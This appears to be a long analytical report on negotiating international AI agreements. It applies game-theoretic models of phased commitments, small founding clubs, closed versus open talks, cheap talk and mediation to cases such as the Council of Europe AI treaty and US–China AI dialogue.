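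The postponement has the same weakness as adopting X before Y. Russia and the United States wanted a process without commitments and now have one. The treaty's supporters still need both governments to consent to binding rules but have little left to offer in exchange. A better package would have tied the flexible wording to something the supporters could keep, such as a promise to settle the legal question by a fixed date.

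Waiting may also mean that parties have to give up more to reach an agreement. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though militaries have not yet adopted them widely. If they do so by 2028, they will give up more by accepting a prohibition than they would now. In the earlier example, if a delay raised A's loss on Y from 2 to 7, the whole package would fail because A would lose 1 overall.

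Uncertainty about legal force can also distort the drafting, because governments may take positions that don't reveal what they could accept. A government that intends to refuse a binding text can agree to strict wording with little risk and look cooperative. Another may resist harmless wording in case it later becomes law.

Reuters reported that some observers want supporters to start a separate process outside the convention. Countries did this for landmines in the 1990s and for cluster munitions a decade later, and got binding treaties without Russia or the United States. A credible threat to do it again might give supporters some of the bargaining power they lack. But several European countries left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from nearby Russia, which had never joined. Governments may find it equally hard to give up autonomous weapons that their rivals keep.

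### How small the first commitment should be

Parties can also agree on every issue but start with modest commitments. This limits what a party loses if another cheats, and it may reveal the cheating before much is at stake.

Suppose a party thinks there is a 0.3 chance that its partner is a cheat. In each round at full stakes, it gains 1 if the partner complies and loses 3 if the partner defects. Cooperation ends after a defection, and there are at most two rounds.

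If the party plays for full stakes at once and a cheat would defect immediately, the first round is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2. The second round happens only with an honest partner and is worth 0.7 × 1, so the total is 0.5. If the first round has one fifth of the stakes, it is worth −0.04, and the total rises to 0.66.

Starting small helps more when trust is low. If there were a 0.5 chance that the other party was a cheat, starting at full stakes would yield −0.5, and the party would do better to stay away. Starting at one fifth of full stakes would yield 0.3.

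But a cheat that understands the plan can behave well in the small round and defect in the large one. The party then learns nothing about its partner from the first round, because it gains 0.2 whoever the partner is, and it expects to lose 0.2 in the second. Its expected total is 0, which is worse than the 0.5 from full stakes with a cheat that defects at once.

Whether a cheat waits depends on how fast the stakes rise. Suppose that it gains nothing by complying and gains in proportion to the stakes by defecting. If the stakes are s now and grow by a factor g each round, defecting now is worth s to the cheat and defecting in the next round is worth δgs. It defects at once only if

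g ≤ 1/δ.

If the stakes rise from one fifth to full in a single step, g = 5, and only a cheat with a δ of 0.2 or less would reveal itself in the first round. A cheat with a δ of 0.8 would do so only if the stakes grew by no more than 25% a round. At that rate, the parties would need eight increases to reach full stakes, and two honest partners would miss out on much of what they could have gained in the meantime.

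The economist Joel Watson developed a fuller theory of this problem in *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002). In his models, neither partner knows whether the other wants lasting cooperation or plans to betray it, and the stakes can change over time. Two honest partners can build up to full cooperation however little they trust each other at first, as long as they start small enough and keep to the schedule. The schedule may be hard to keep because, after a few good rounds, honest partners will want to skip ahead to full stakes, which would also suit a partner who is waiting to betray them.

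Governments negotiating over AI seldom know whether they have time for eight rounds. If each round were a yearly review, a schedule that began in 2027 would not reach full strength until 2035, and models might become dangerous well before then. Many small steps, such as exchanging contact details and attending workshops, are also easy for a government that secretly plans to exceed a limit on computing power. Letting inspectors into one large data center is still a limited step, but it would be a better test because it would be harder for a government with something to hide.

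Phasing can matter even when the parties have no doubts about each other's motives. In *Engineering Cooperation*, Langlois and Langlois (2001) model agreements that rivals carry out in phases without outside enforcement. They ask whether a schedule can make each side prefer carrying out the next phase to breaking the agreement. START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, was such an agreement. It set ceilings for three, five and seven years after it took effect, so neither country had to disarm far ahead of the other.

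The payoffs from the first section show how a schedule can help. With constant stakes, a party complies if δ is at least 0.5. If the stakes grow by a factor g each period, a defector also gives up larger gains later, and the threshold falls to 0.5/g. If the stakes grow by 25% each period (g = 1.25), a party with a δ of 0.4 would comply.

This lasts only until the agreement reaches its full size. The threshold then returns to 0.5, and the same party defects. If the others know when that will happen, they have no reason to comply in the period before it, and by the same reasoning none in any earlier period, so the schedule fails from the start. Phasing therefore cannot sustain an agreement that the parties would break once it was fully in force.

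The two uses of a schedule also conflict. Promising much larger gains later makes every party behave well now, including those that plan to cheat later. If the gains grow slowly, those parties reveal themselves sooner, but the others have less reason to be patient. A first step that improved monitoring would ease this conflict, because the parties could rely less on each other's good behavior as evidence.

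### First steps that rivals could risk

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines where governments that distrust each other could begin working together on AI safety. It identifies four risks of joint work, which might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give a hostile partner an opportunity to do damage. The paper then examines how far these risks arise in four areas of research.

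| Area | Example | A risk in working together |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Proving how much computing power a training run used | A partner could build in a hidden flaw that lets it pretend to comply |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A government could push standards that favor its own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | Computing power for safety research | A partner could use it to build more capable or harmful systems |
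| Evaluations | Testing what a model knows about biological weapons | The tests could reveal sensitive security information |

Bucknall and colleagues think verification and protocols are easier places to start than infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against trying the latter two. A method for proving how much computing power a company used is unlikely to improve anyone's models, and protocols mostly consist of what all the parties already know. Rivals could guard against hidden flaws in verification tools by developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find weaknesses.

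Rivals have taken steps of this kind before. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways of verifying limits on nuclear tests. In the early 1960s, the United States also shared basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear explosions. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and that both countries gained if neither had an accident.

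The ranking covers only risks, because the study did not set out to measure benefits, and this is an important gap for a staged agenda. Governments may be able to negotiate a common definition of an AI incident safely and still be no closer to a limit on computing power. Verification research looks more promising on both risk and benefit, because parties to an agreement have less to fear from each other when they can reliably detect breaches. It could also help governments that are not yet sure they want a limit, since they could develop the tools without promising to use them.

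But research may not stay separate from practice for long. Testing an inspection method eventually requires a real data center, and Bucknall and colleagues note that inspectors there could learn about its hardware and security systems. A government that was comfortable with joint research could still refuse to allow such a test. Other governments would then struggle to tell whether it was protecting a secret or planning to break the agreement.

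### Starting with few parties

A forum can also begin with a few governments and admit the rest later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that this can produce deeper cooperation than inviting everyone at the start. The states that want the most cooperation set the terms, and others join when they are ready to accept them.

In the earlier example, A, B and C had ideal points of 2, 5 and 8 on a scale where 0 meant no rule, and A would accept nothing above 4. Suppose all three join the agreement at the start and set the rule at 4, and an accident later moves A's ideal point to 3. The rule stays at 4, because a stricter one would be further from A's ideal.

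Suppose that B and C begin alone and agree on 6. A stays outside at first because its ideal is 2, which is closer to 0 than to 6. After the accident, A's ideal is 3, which is equally far from 0 and 6, so A can join. C will then block any attempt to weaken the rule. All three parties end up with a rule of 6 instead of 4, although their preferences are the same in both cases.

The argument holds only if A changes its mind or wants something that only members get. Otherwise A may prefer to stay outside and benefit from the other two's restraint. The founders must also be able to tolerate limits on themselves while A remains free. That is plausible for a shared testing standard but much less so for a limit on computing power, because a club without the United States or China would leave out one of the two main developers, and the other would be very unlikely to hold back alone. The two governments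 could form the smallest useful club themselves and invite others later, although their talks are confidential.

Instead, each has been building its own larger group. The US State Department launched Pax Silica, its supply-chain group, in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration. According to Tanner and colleagues, ten of the 24 signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Kazakhstan and the European Union, joined after the second summit in June 2026. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement.

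China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions. Its 29 founding countries signed the agreement in July 2026. Chinese officials plan to base it in Shanghai and describe it as a place for countries to cooperate on innovation.

Neither group fits the theory of Downs and colleagues very well. In that theory, founders begin with a demanding rule and protect it as the membership grows. Pax Silica's declaration is not binding, and its members joined to secure their supplies. The Chinese organization is also growing quickly, and it emphasizes sharing in AI's benefits. So far, neither group has a strict limit on AI that admitting reluctant members early could weaken.

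These groups could still affect a wider agreement. If the United States and China each spoke for a bloc, two negotiators could settle what 50 governments might never agree on. But members of a bloc do not all want the same things, so each leader would have to bargain with its partners as well as its rival. The groups also give governments an alternative to a wider deal. Mannix and colleagues found that people in their experiment earned more as their predetermined alternatives to a deal improved. A government with secure chip supplies or development aid from its bloc can likewise hold out for better terms. If each side's alternative became good enough, there would be no common agreement that both preferred. In the first example, A would refuse the package of X and Y if its own club already gave it 5.

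Early projects may divide the two groups further, even if other governments could use them. The United States plans to fund a system that tracks shipments of chips and minerals, first in a trial at Panama's ports and customs offices and then, if that succeeds, in other member countries. A reliable record of where chips go would help enforce a limit on computing power. But China would have had no part in designing the system and would have reason to suspect hidden weaknesses in it. Bucknall and colleagues argue for developing verification tools jointly because governments are more likely to trust, and therefore use, tools they helped build.

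## Closing talks to the public and to observers

In closed talks, governments hide their positions and drafts from the public, from observers such as advocacy groups and companies, or from both. This privacy makes it easier for governments to offer concessions, but harder for voters to stop them from doing so. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, outsiders could follow the text almost hour by hour.

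### Why negotiators take a harder line in public

Stasavage (2004) models this trade-off in *Open-Door or Closed-Door*. A representative bargains on behalf of constituents, who might be voters, a parliament or an industry. The representative knows more than they do about what can be achieved, and may not share their aims. The constituents always see the result, but they see which positions the representative takes only if the talks are open.

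Suppose a negotiator can demand that a rival open all its data centers to inspectors, or propose a compromise that covers only the largest. Voters at home value full inspection at 10, the compromise at 6 and no agreement at 0. The negotiator knows whether the rival would accept the full demand, but voters put the chance at 50%. They also think there is a 30% chance that the negotiator is biased, perhaps through ties to companies that want a quick deal. A biased negotiator would prefer the compromise even if the rival would accept full inspection, while a loyal one would prefer it only if the rival would refuse.

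If the talks are open and voters see a compromise, they cannot tell whether a loyal negotiator has met a firm rival or a biased one has given in. Loyal negotiators would compromise half the time and biased ones always, so the chance that a negotiator who compromises is biased is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5),

or about 46%. A negotiator who makes the full demand looks loyal. Even a loyal negotiator who knows that the rival will refuse may therefore make the demand anyway, in order to keep the job. This is called posturing, and a biased negotiator has the same reason to do it. If both kinds posture, the talks succeed only when the rival would accept full inspection, and voters can expect 0.5 × 10, or 5.

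Now suppose that the talks are closed and voters cannot tell from the final text who proposed what, which is plausible when many governments draft it together. Then nobody gains by posturing. A loyal negotiator gets 10 or 6 with equal probability, for an average of 8, and a biased one always gets 6. Voters can expect 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6, or 7.4. They do better without watching, although a biased negotiator sometimes gives up inspections that the rival would have allowed.

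The result changes if voters are more suspicious and a hard line is less likely to wreck the talks.

| What voters can expect | Rival accepts full demand 50% of the time | Rival accepts full demand 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Open talks** | 5 | 8 |
| **Closed talks, 30% chance of bias** | 7.4 | 8.24 |
| **Closed talks, 50% chance of bias** | 7 | 7.6 |

If b is the chance of bias and p is the chance that the rival would accept the full demand, open talks are better for voters when

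4bp > 6(1 − p).

The left side is the loss from bias, since a biased negotiator gives up 4 whenever the rival would have accepted. The right side is the loss from posturing, which gives up a compromise worth 6 whenever the rival would have refused.

Stasavage draws four hypotheses from the original model about when open or closed talks work better and who will prefer each. By the logic of the example, constituents should want open talks when they have good reason to suspect their negotiator and would lose little if the talks failed. Negotiators have an additional reason to prefer closed talks, because nobody can blame them for a concession. Stasavage finds support for the hypotheses in eighteenth-century disputes over whether parliaments should debate in public and in the more recent dispute over opening the EU's Council of Ministers.

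The case for opening talks to the public depends heavily on the possibility that negotiators are biased. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* models negotiators who differ only in how well they judge the other side's preferences, so the public has no bias to guard against. When talks are public, the less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to hide their lack of skill, which makes delay and failure more likely. Closed talks are therefore more efficient in this model.

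Watching the talks may not tell voters much about bias either. If loyal and biased negotiators all take a hard line, public scrutiny prevents some bad concessions, but voters still do not know whom to trust.

Posturing does more damage when many parties decide by consensus. If each of five governments has an independent 20% chance of wrecking the talks with a public demand that it cannot drop, the talks have about a one in three chance of surviving (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

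Voters know little about AI, and they may reasonably suspect that their government is too close to its AI companies. Both problems seem to favor open negotiations. But if the talks are about limiting dangerous systems, failing to agree could do far more harm than a somewhat weak agreement, and that favors closed talks.

### What ministers did when their meetings opened

The EU offers some evidence on how negotiators respond to openness. Its Council of Ministers, where member governments negotiate laws, met almost entirely in secret until the late 1990s. A 2001 regulation made public access to the Council's documents the default, and the Council has streamed its debates on legislation since 2009.

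*Negotiating with your mouth full* (Kleine and Huntington, 2024) examines how often ministers took informal breaks, especially for lunch, between 1990 and 2019. Nobody takes minutes during these breaks. The breaks became much more common over the period, and ministers often used them to discuss controversial subjects. Their use varied with transparency reforms and with governments' worries about hostile campaigns at home, particularly by opponents of the EU.

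In an earlier draft of the study, Kleine counted 790 meal breaks at 2,270 meetings between 1990 and 2018. Only one person from each country, usually the minister, attends a working lunch. At a 2013 meeting on farm policy, the chair interrupted the public session for lunch and then announced that the ministers had reached a compromise. As in the closed talks of the worked example, the public learned the result but not which governments had given way.

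The Council had defended its secrecy with much the same argument as Stasavage's model. When the *Guardian* took it to court over access to documents in the 1990s, the Council argued that members often have to move from their positions and sometimes abandon their national instructions, and that they could not do this if they constantly had to worry about their recorded positions becoming public.

The EU also grew as the publicity of its meetings changed. It admitted three countries in 1995 and twelve more between 2004 and 2007, and the share of meetings with a meal break rose around 1995, 2000 and 2005. One close observer compared the crowded meetings to a railway station at rush hour. Ministers may have wanted meal breaks as much to talk in a smaller group as to avoid cameras.

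The study also measures how often ministers met privately, not how often they agreed. In *How lunch breaks reduce transparency and help EU leaders reach agreement*, Kleine and Huntington (2024) conclude that the lunches make agreement easier. Council officials told Kleine the same, though they help organize the lunches and may overrate them.

The study is better evidence that openness rules can push bargaining into private settings. If the UN streamed every session of its Global Dialogue on AI, delegates could still settle the difficult points over dinner. Smaller delegations might then be worse off than before if they did not know where those private talks were taking place.

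### When parties choose secrecy

Investment disputes offer a different kind of evidence, because the parties can decide case by case whether to publish the outcome. A company that thinks a foreign government has broken its promises can file a claim at the World Bank's arbitration center, the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes. The center announces each claim, but either side can usually keep the final ruling secret, and most settlements stay secret too.

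In *Predictability Versus Flexibility*, Hafner-Burton, Steinert-Threlkeld and Victor (2016) collected the 246 cases that ended between 1972 and early 2012, about 40% of which had secret outcomes. They expected secrecy for two reasons, which resemble the two sides of Stasavage's model. Parties who must keep working together might need privacy to make concessions, and governments might want to hide that they had broken their word.

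They found signs of both. The odds of secrecy were more than twice as high in disputes over mines, power plants, roads and other long-lived projects, where the company cannot easily leave and the government still needs it. Secrecy was also more common when a government had already lost cases in public. In the model, the probability of a secret outcome is below 14% for a government with no such losses, above 60% for one with two, and close to 100% for one with four or more. These predictions hold the number of past public cases fixed, but each public loss also adds a case. By the study's estimates, one more public loss raises the odds of secrecy by about half when both effects are counted, a much smaller increase than the predictions suggest.

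Closed proceedings can keep important information from the public. When the German company Siemens brought a claim against Argentina, public scrutiny led to the discovery that it had obtained its contracts through corruption, and it had to abandon the award it had won. Hafner-Burton and colleagues also found less secrecy when the investor's home government had ratified an international convention against bribery.

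The center's efforts at openness did not reduce secrecy either. The predicted chance of a secret outcome was about 35% for cases filed from 1995 onward and about 50% for those filed after 2005. The researchers cannot say whether the reforms increased secrecy or had no effect.

The study explains when parties choose secrecy, but it cannot show that secrecy helped them settle, especially since it counts a settlement as secret unless the parties publish its terms. It also covers arbitrations between companies and governments, usually over existing promises, whereas AI negotiators are mostly trying to write new rules. The findings are more relevant to disputes that arise after an agreement is made. If an AI agreement let parties settle complaints about breaches in private, a government that broke the agreement could keep its reputation, and others would go on trusting it because they wouldn't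 know about the breach.

### How the public reacts to closed talks

Governments that negotiate in private may still need public support at home for the agreement they reach. Myrick (2023), in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, surveyed American adults about security and economic agreements and randomly varied the government's stated reason for secrecy. Respondents generally disliked secrecy. They were more willing to accept it when the talks involved sensitive information or when it made an agreement more likely, and less willing when the government wanted to avoid domestic criticism.

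*Estimating the causal effect of transparency on policy evaluations* reports a survey experiment in Germany. People were almost 16% less likely to approve of an agreement that governments had negotiated without transparency than of an otherwise identical one.

These penalties are probably larger in surveys than in practice, because researchers tell respondents how the talks took place, while most voters never find out. But a government cannot count on voters not finding out. The closed trade talks between the EU and the United States led to large protests in Germany. A negotiator who avoids posturing by closing the talks might therefore still lose the ratification vote.

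Myrick's results also suggest that it matters why people think talks are closed. A government that closes talks on inspecting data centers can plausibly say it is protecting security secrets. That explanation is less plausible for talks on general principles, such as those on the first AI treaty.

### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. In 2022 its Committee on Artificial Intelligence began work on a binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Several non-member countries took part, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Advocacy groups, academics and companies could attend the committee's meetings as observers but could not vote, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

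In September 2022, the United States proposed that only potential parties to the treaty should belong to the group that drafted it. *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an account by the International Chamber of Commerce, which attended as an observer, reports that Canada and the United Kingdom supported the proposal and that the minutes recorded it as approved, although the committee had not formally approved it. When the committee met again in January 2023, observers objected, and comments from Slovenia, Austria and other delegations suggested that the committee might reverse the decision. The UK and the EU then proposed keeping the restriction, and the other governments agreed.

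The United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public, according to a Euractiv report quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Anonymous sources in the report also said that the United States had pressured the Council of Europe's secretariat over the minutes. The secretariat had its own reason to cooperate, because it wanted the United States to sign the convention.

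The American request fits Stasavage's model. A delegate who proposes a compromise on rules for companies may face complaints from those companies within hours and from advocacy groups soon after. A government that has to defend its first position in public will find it harder to abandon. The United States could also leave the talks more easily than most other participants because it was not a member of the organization, so governments that wanted it to join a treaty had reason to accept its conditions. The rule kept out business lobbyists as well as human rights groups; Meta and Microsoft were both at the January meeting.

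The committee still gave observers some access. The drafting group would send them finished sections before each full meeting, and they could reply in writing. Their comments would then take up a substantial part of the meeting. *CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, quotes the committee's decision, which promised an "inclusive and transparent negotiation process".

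Observers did not think written comments made up for losing their seats. In Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes point out that civil society had attended every meeting of the expert group that did the preparatory work for the treaty, where observers made suggestions and worked directly with national delegations. They argue that closing the drafting violated the committee's terms of reference. They blame the example of the 2001 Cybercrime Convention, a treaty on police cooperation, and would have preferred the model of the Council of Europe's updated privacy convention, which civil society helped shape in open talks.

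Closed meetings also make it harder for observers to suggest useful wording. An observer in the room can hear which government objects to a clause and why, and can suggest wording that meets the objection, but someone who receives the finished section has to guess what the objections were. In July 2023, civil society groups said that the drafting group was still excluding them from both its formal and informal meetings.

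### What the treaty asks of companies

The main dispute was whether the treaty should cover private companies. In June 2023, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported an American-led push to leave them out and said this could make the treaty nearly worthless. Civil society groups wanted a broad scope and no blanket exemption for national security or defense, according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023).

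The final treaty requires governments to apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Governments must also address the risks from other companies' uses of AI in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Each government has to declare whether it will apply the treaty's main principles and obligations to those companies or take "other appropriate measures". Governments do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and the treaty excludes national defense.

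The choice lets governments with very different laws join the same treaty, but it makes a breach harder to identify. If a government chooses other measures and does very little about a risky product, its partners will have to argue over what was appropriate. The declarations at least let outsiders compare what each government declared with what it does.

The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page records that the organization adopted the treaty on May 17, 2024 and opened it for signature on September 5. Ten parties signed that day, including the United States, the UK, Israel and the EU. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in early 2025. Signing alone does not bind a government to carry out the treaty. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

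### Agreement, weaker content, or both?

The order of events fits the view that closed drafting helped governments agree. They finished within about 16 months of the January 2023 decision, and the United States signed at the first opportunity. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reproduces the official announcement, which lists 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries as the treaty's drafters, a large group to bring to consensus on a binding text.

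But EU legislation may explain the timing better. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, wanted to settle the AI Act first. In August 2022 it told EU countries to pause their participation in the treaty negotiations, and it did not receive its own mandate to negotiate until that November. EU lawmakers reached a deal on the act in December 2023, five months before the treaty's adoption. Open talks might also have had to wait for the act.

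The evidence that closure weakened the treaty is also mixed. Statewatch notes that the committee's first draft, which it wrote before drafting moved behind closed doors, already covered only AI systems that public bodies operate. Several governments had asked in written comments for the treaty to cover the private sector too. The final text goes further on companies than the first draft did, but not as far as those governments and the observers wanted. Closed drafting cannot have caused the first draft's narrow scope, but it may have helped the United States resist a broader rule.

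The secrecy was incomplete. Statewatch published the first draft and governments' comments on it in January 2023, and Euractiv reported the American position on companies that June, while the talks were still going on. If the secrecy was meant to spare the United States public criticism, it worked only in part. The public still did not learn which compromises delegates offered, who refused them or what they got in return.

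Nobody can compare the treaty with the one that open talks would have produced. The United States might have left, and the others could then have adopted a stronger rule that did not cover the country with the largest AI companies. It might have accepted a stronger rule under public pressure. Or the parties might have reached the same compromise, because the American government could not promise new laws on private companies without Congress. Under a consensus rule, the result depended mainly on how strong a rule the United States would accept, and the public record does not show whether it reached that limit.

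Some of this would become clearer if the committee published its internal drafts and minutes. Cafiero, in *Digital Accountability can re-legitimate Multilateralism*, proposes that international organizations do this as a rule. They would keep talks confidential during negotiations, then release agendas, non-sensitive minutes and successive drafts within six to twelve months of the end. Voters could then judge a concession alongside what their government got in return. But a negotiator who expected publication before the next election would still have some reason to posture.

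The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, has tried another compromise. It webcasts its plenary sessions and lets accredited observers follow some informal talks if they agree not to share on social media what they hear, according to KEI (2025), an advocacy group that wants the World Health Organization to adopt similar practices for its pandemic negotiations. Under these terms, observers could have explained to the AI treaty's drafters how a clause might fail, but they could not have alerted the public in time to change it. The United States might also still have refused to speak freely in front of companies and campaigners it could not force to keep quiet.

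## Confidential talks between two parties

Two states may bargain more freely in a confidential bilateral channel because it excludes other governments as well as the public. But neither state can check most of what the other tells it, and whether they believe each other depends partly on who else is listening.

### When a private message is believable

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows a fact and can tell it to two listeners, separately or together. Everything the speaker says is cheap talk. Each listener then chooses an action that affects the speaker.

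Suppose state A knows whether its AI program is strong or weak, but a rival and an ally do not. The rival will make concessions if it thinks A is strong and press its advantage if it thinks A is weak. A's incentive to be honest is what it gains when a listener believes the truth instead of the opposite. With the rival, A gains 2 from being believed if it is strong but loses 3 if it is weak, so it would rather bluff when it is weak. The rival knows this and ignores whatever A tells it in private.

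Listeners can believe A only if it loses nothing by being honest in either case. When A speaks to both at once, the same test applies to the sum of its two gains. In the first four rows of the table, the rival's numbers stay at 2 and −3, and only A's relationship with its ally changes. In the last row, the rival's numbers are 2 and 1.

| | Gain from honesty with the ally (A strong, A weak) | Total in public (A strong, A weak) | Who can believe A |
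|---|---|---|---|
| **Subversion** | 2, 2 | 4, −1 | The ally, in private |
| **One-sided discipline** | 4, 4 | 6, 1 | The ally in private, both in public |
| **Mutual discipline** | −1, 4 | 1, 1 | Both, but only in public |
| **No communication** | 2, −1 | 4, −4 | Nobody |
| **Full communication** | 2, 2 | 4, 3 | Both, in private or in public |

In the first row, A and its ally plan their defenses together, and both need accurate information. If A is weak, it can admit this to the ally in private, but not while the rival is listening. In the second row, the ally matters more to A. Misleading the ally would now hurt A more than bluffing the rival could help it, so A tells the truth in public and the rival learns it too.

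In the third row, A wants its ally to think A is weak, because the ally would then send more chips. In private, A would tell the rival that it was strong and the ally that it was weak, and neither would believe it. In public, A has to tell both the same thing, so its claim becomes believable. In the fourth row, A wants both listeners to think it is strong, so neither a public nor a private statement is believable. In the last row, even a weak A wants the rival to know the truth, perhaps because the rival would then slow its own program.

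Farrell and Gibbons prove that a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private would also be honest with both in public. This result depends on there being only two possible facts. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, adds a third and finds cases in which the speaker can inform the listeners privately but would not be believed in public. A real AI program can be weak, middling or strong, so privacy may be useful more often than the original model implies.

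A state may prefer to say nothing in public even when it could be believed. This happens in the third row if, without further information, the rival cautiously treats A as strong and the ally generously treats it as weak. Telling the truth gives A 1 whether it is strong or weak, while silence gives it 2 if it is strong and 4 if it is weak. A therefore stays silent in both cases, and the listeners learn nothing from its silence.

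The model leaves out reputation and any means of checking a claim, both of which would make lying riskier. It also assumes that private talk stays private. If A expected its ally to pass everything on to the rival, A would speak to the ally as if the rival were in the room. Farrell and Gibbons apply their subversion case to summits, where they think making every statement public might leave only posturing.

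### A go-between who keeps secrets

A third party can sometimes get honest answers that two rivals would not give each other. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) study two states that dispute a prize worth 1. The prize could be territory or, in an AI agreement, the total computing power the two states are allowed to use. Each state is either strong or weak, and only it knows which. If they fail to agree, the conflict destroys part of the prize.

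Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1, and conflict would destroy a fifth of it. Two equally strong states would each expect 0.4 from conflict. If one were strong and the other weak, the strong state would expect 0.7 and the weak one 0.1. Each state has a 60% chance of being strong, so a strong state that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.52, from conflict. It therefore refuses a simple offer of half.

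The two states could talk directly, say how strong they are and divide the prize accordingly. But a weak state would be tempted to claim to be strong. The only way to discourage this is for the talks to fail fairly often when both sides claim strength.

A mediator instead asks each side for a private report and then publicly recommends a division, which either side may refuse. The table compares the best possible results of each method, using the formulas from Hörner and colleagues.

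| Reports | Direct talks | Mediator |
|---|---|---|
| **Both weak** | Half each | Half each |
| **One strong, one weak** | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 two times in three, otherwise half each |
| **Both strong** | Half each one time in six, otherwise conflict | Half each four times in nine, otherwise conflict |
| **Overall chance of conflict** | 30% | 20% |

The mediator does better by being vague. When it recommends an equal split, a strong state cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. With these numbers, there is a one in three chance that the opponent is weak, in which case conflict would give the strong state 0.7. Otherwise, conflict would give it 0.4. The average is 0.5, the same as the mediator's recommendation, so the strong state has no reason to refuse.

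This also makes honesty more attractive to a weak state. It gets 0.3 if it admits weakness directly to a strong opponent, but telling the mediator instead sometimes gets it half, which raises its average against a strong opponent to about 0.37. Because the weak state has less reason to bluff, the mediator can let more pairs of strong states settle.

Hörner and colleagues prove that a mediator who can only recommend a division prevents as much conflict as an arbitrator who can impose one. In this example, though, mediation beats direct talks only when the chance that a state is strong is between one half and two thirds. Below that range the best direct talks do equally well, and above it everyone accepts half anyway. Mediation has a wider advantage when conflict is so destructive that a strong state would lose more by fighting another strong state than it would gain by fighting a weak one.

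The mediator must also be willing to give up. When both sides report that they are strong, the mediator must walk out five times in nine, even though each side would rather take half than fight. If the parties expected the mediator to relent, weak states would claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues concede that without a firm commitment to quit, mediation may work no better than direct talks. A prime minister who mediates after publicly promising a deal on AI may find that commitment very hard to make.

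The kind of information the states hide also matters. In this model, they hide how well they would do in a conflict. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage in separate private meetings when each side hides only its own cost of fighting. A mediator might therefore help more when governments conceal how good their AI models are than when they conceal how much they fear an accident.

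The ideal mediator in the model has no information of its own and, unlike the chairs in Tallberg's studies, favors neither side. A mediator between the United States and China would need both governments to trust it with secrets about their most advanced AI models. So far the two governments have talked about AI directly.

### Back channels and the people they leave out

Negotiation scholars use "back channels" for official talks held in secret, alongside or instead of acknowledged ones. Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, argues that leaders use back channels to reduce the risks of starting to negotiate. They can find out what the other side wants without giving it public recognition, and their opponents at home cannot attack a proposal they have not heard of. But people who had no part in a secret deal may not support it later.

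The usual example is the 1993 talks in Norway between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. Two Israeli academics began them with a Palestinian official, so the Israeli government could deny involvement if the talks failed. Israeli officials joined only after the early meetings looked promising. The two sides reached the Oslo agreement within months, while publicly acknowledged talks in Washington were getting nowhere. Groups on both sides then attacked the agreement. Hamas carried out bombings, and an Israeli who opposed the agreement assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995.

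Secrecy was only partly to blame for this, since the same groups would probably have fought any agreement with the same concessions. An open process might also have collapsed before producing an agreement. But the negotiators had not used the talks to win over the people who would have to carry out the agreement or live under it.

Back channels can also leave out experts. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, the US national security adviser, negotiated the outline of a nuclear arms deal with the Soviet ambassador without telling the American delegation officially handling the subject. The outline left unclear whether a freeze on missiles would cover those on submarines, and the two governments took about another year to settle the point. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, criticized the arrangement in *Doubletalk* (1980).

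The American and Chinese governments do not hide that they are talking about AI, but they keep most of the content to themselves, so their talks are only partly a back channel. They leave out legislators and most of the companies that build the models, among others, and any of these could later obstruct an agreement.

### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Fudan University. The two sides held the first session in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a senior National Security Council official and the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology led the American side, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, although the ministry also has an arms control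 department.

In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The narrow statement did not specify what human control requires or give either side a way to check the other. Asia Society nevertheless called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries as of mid-2026.

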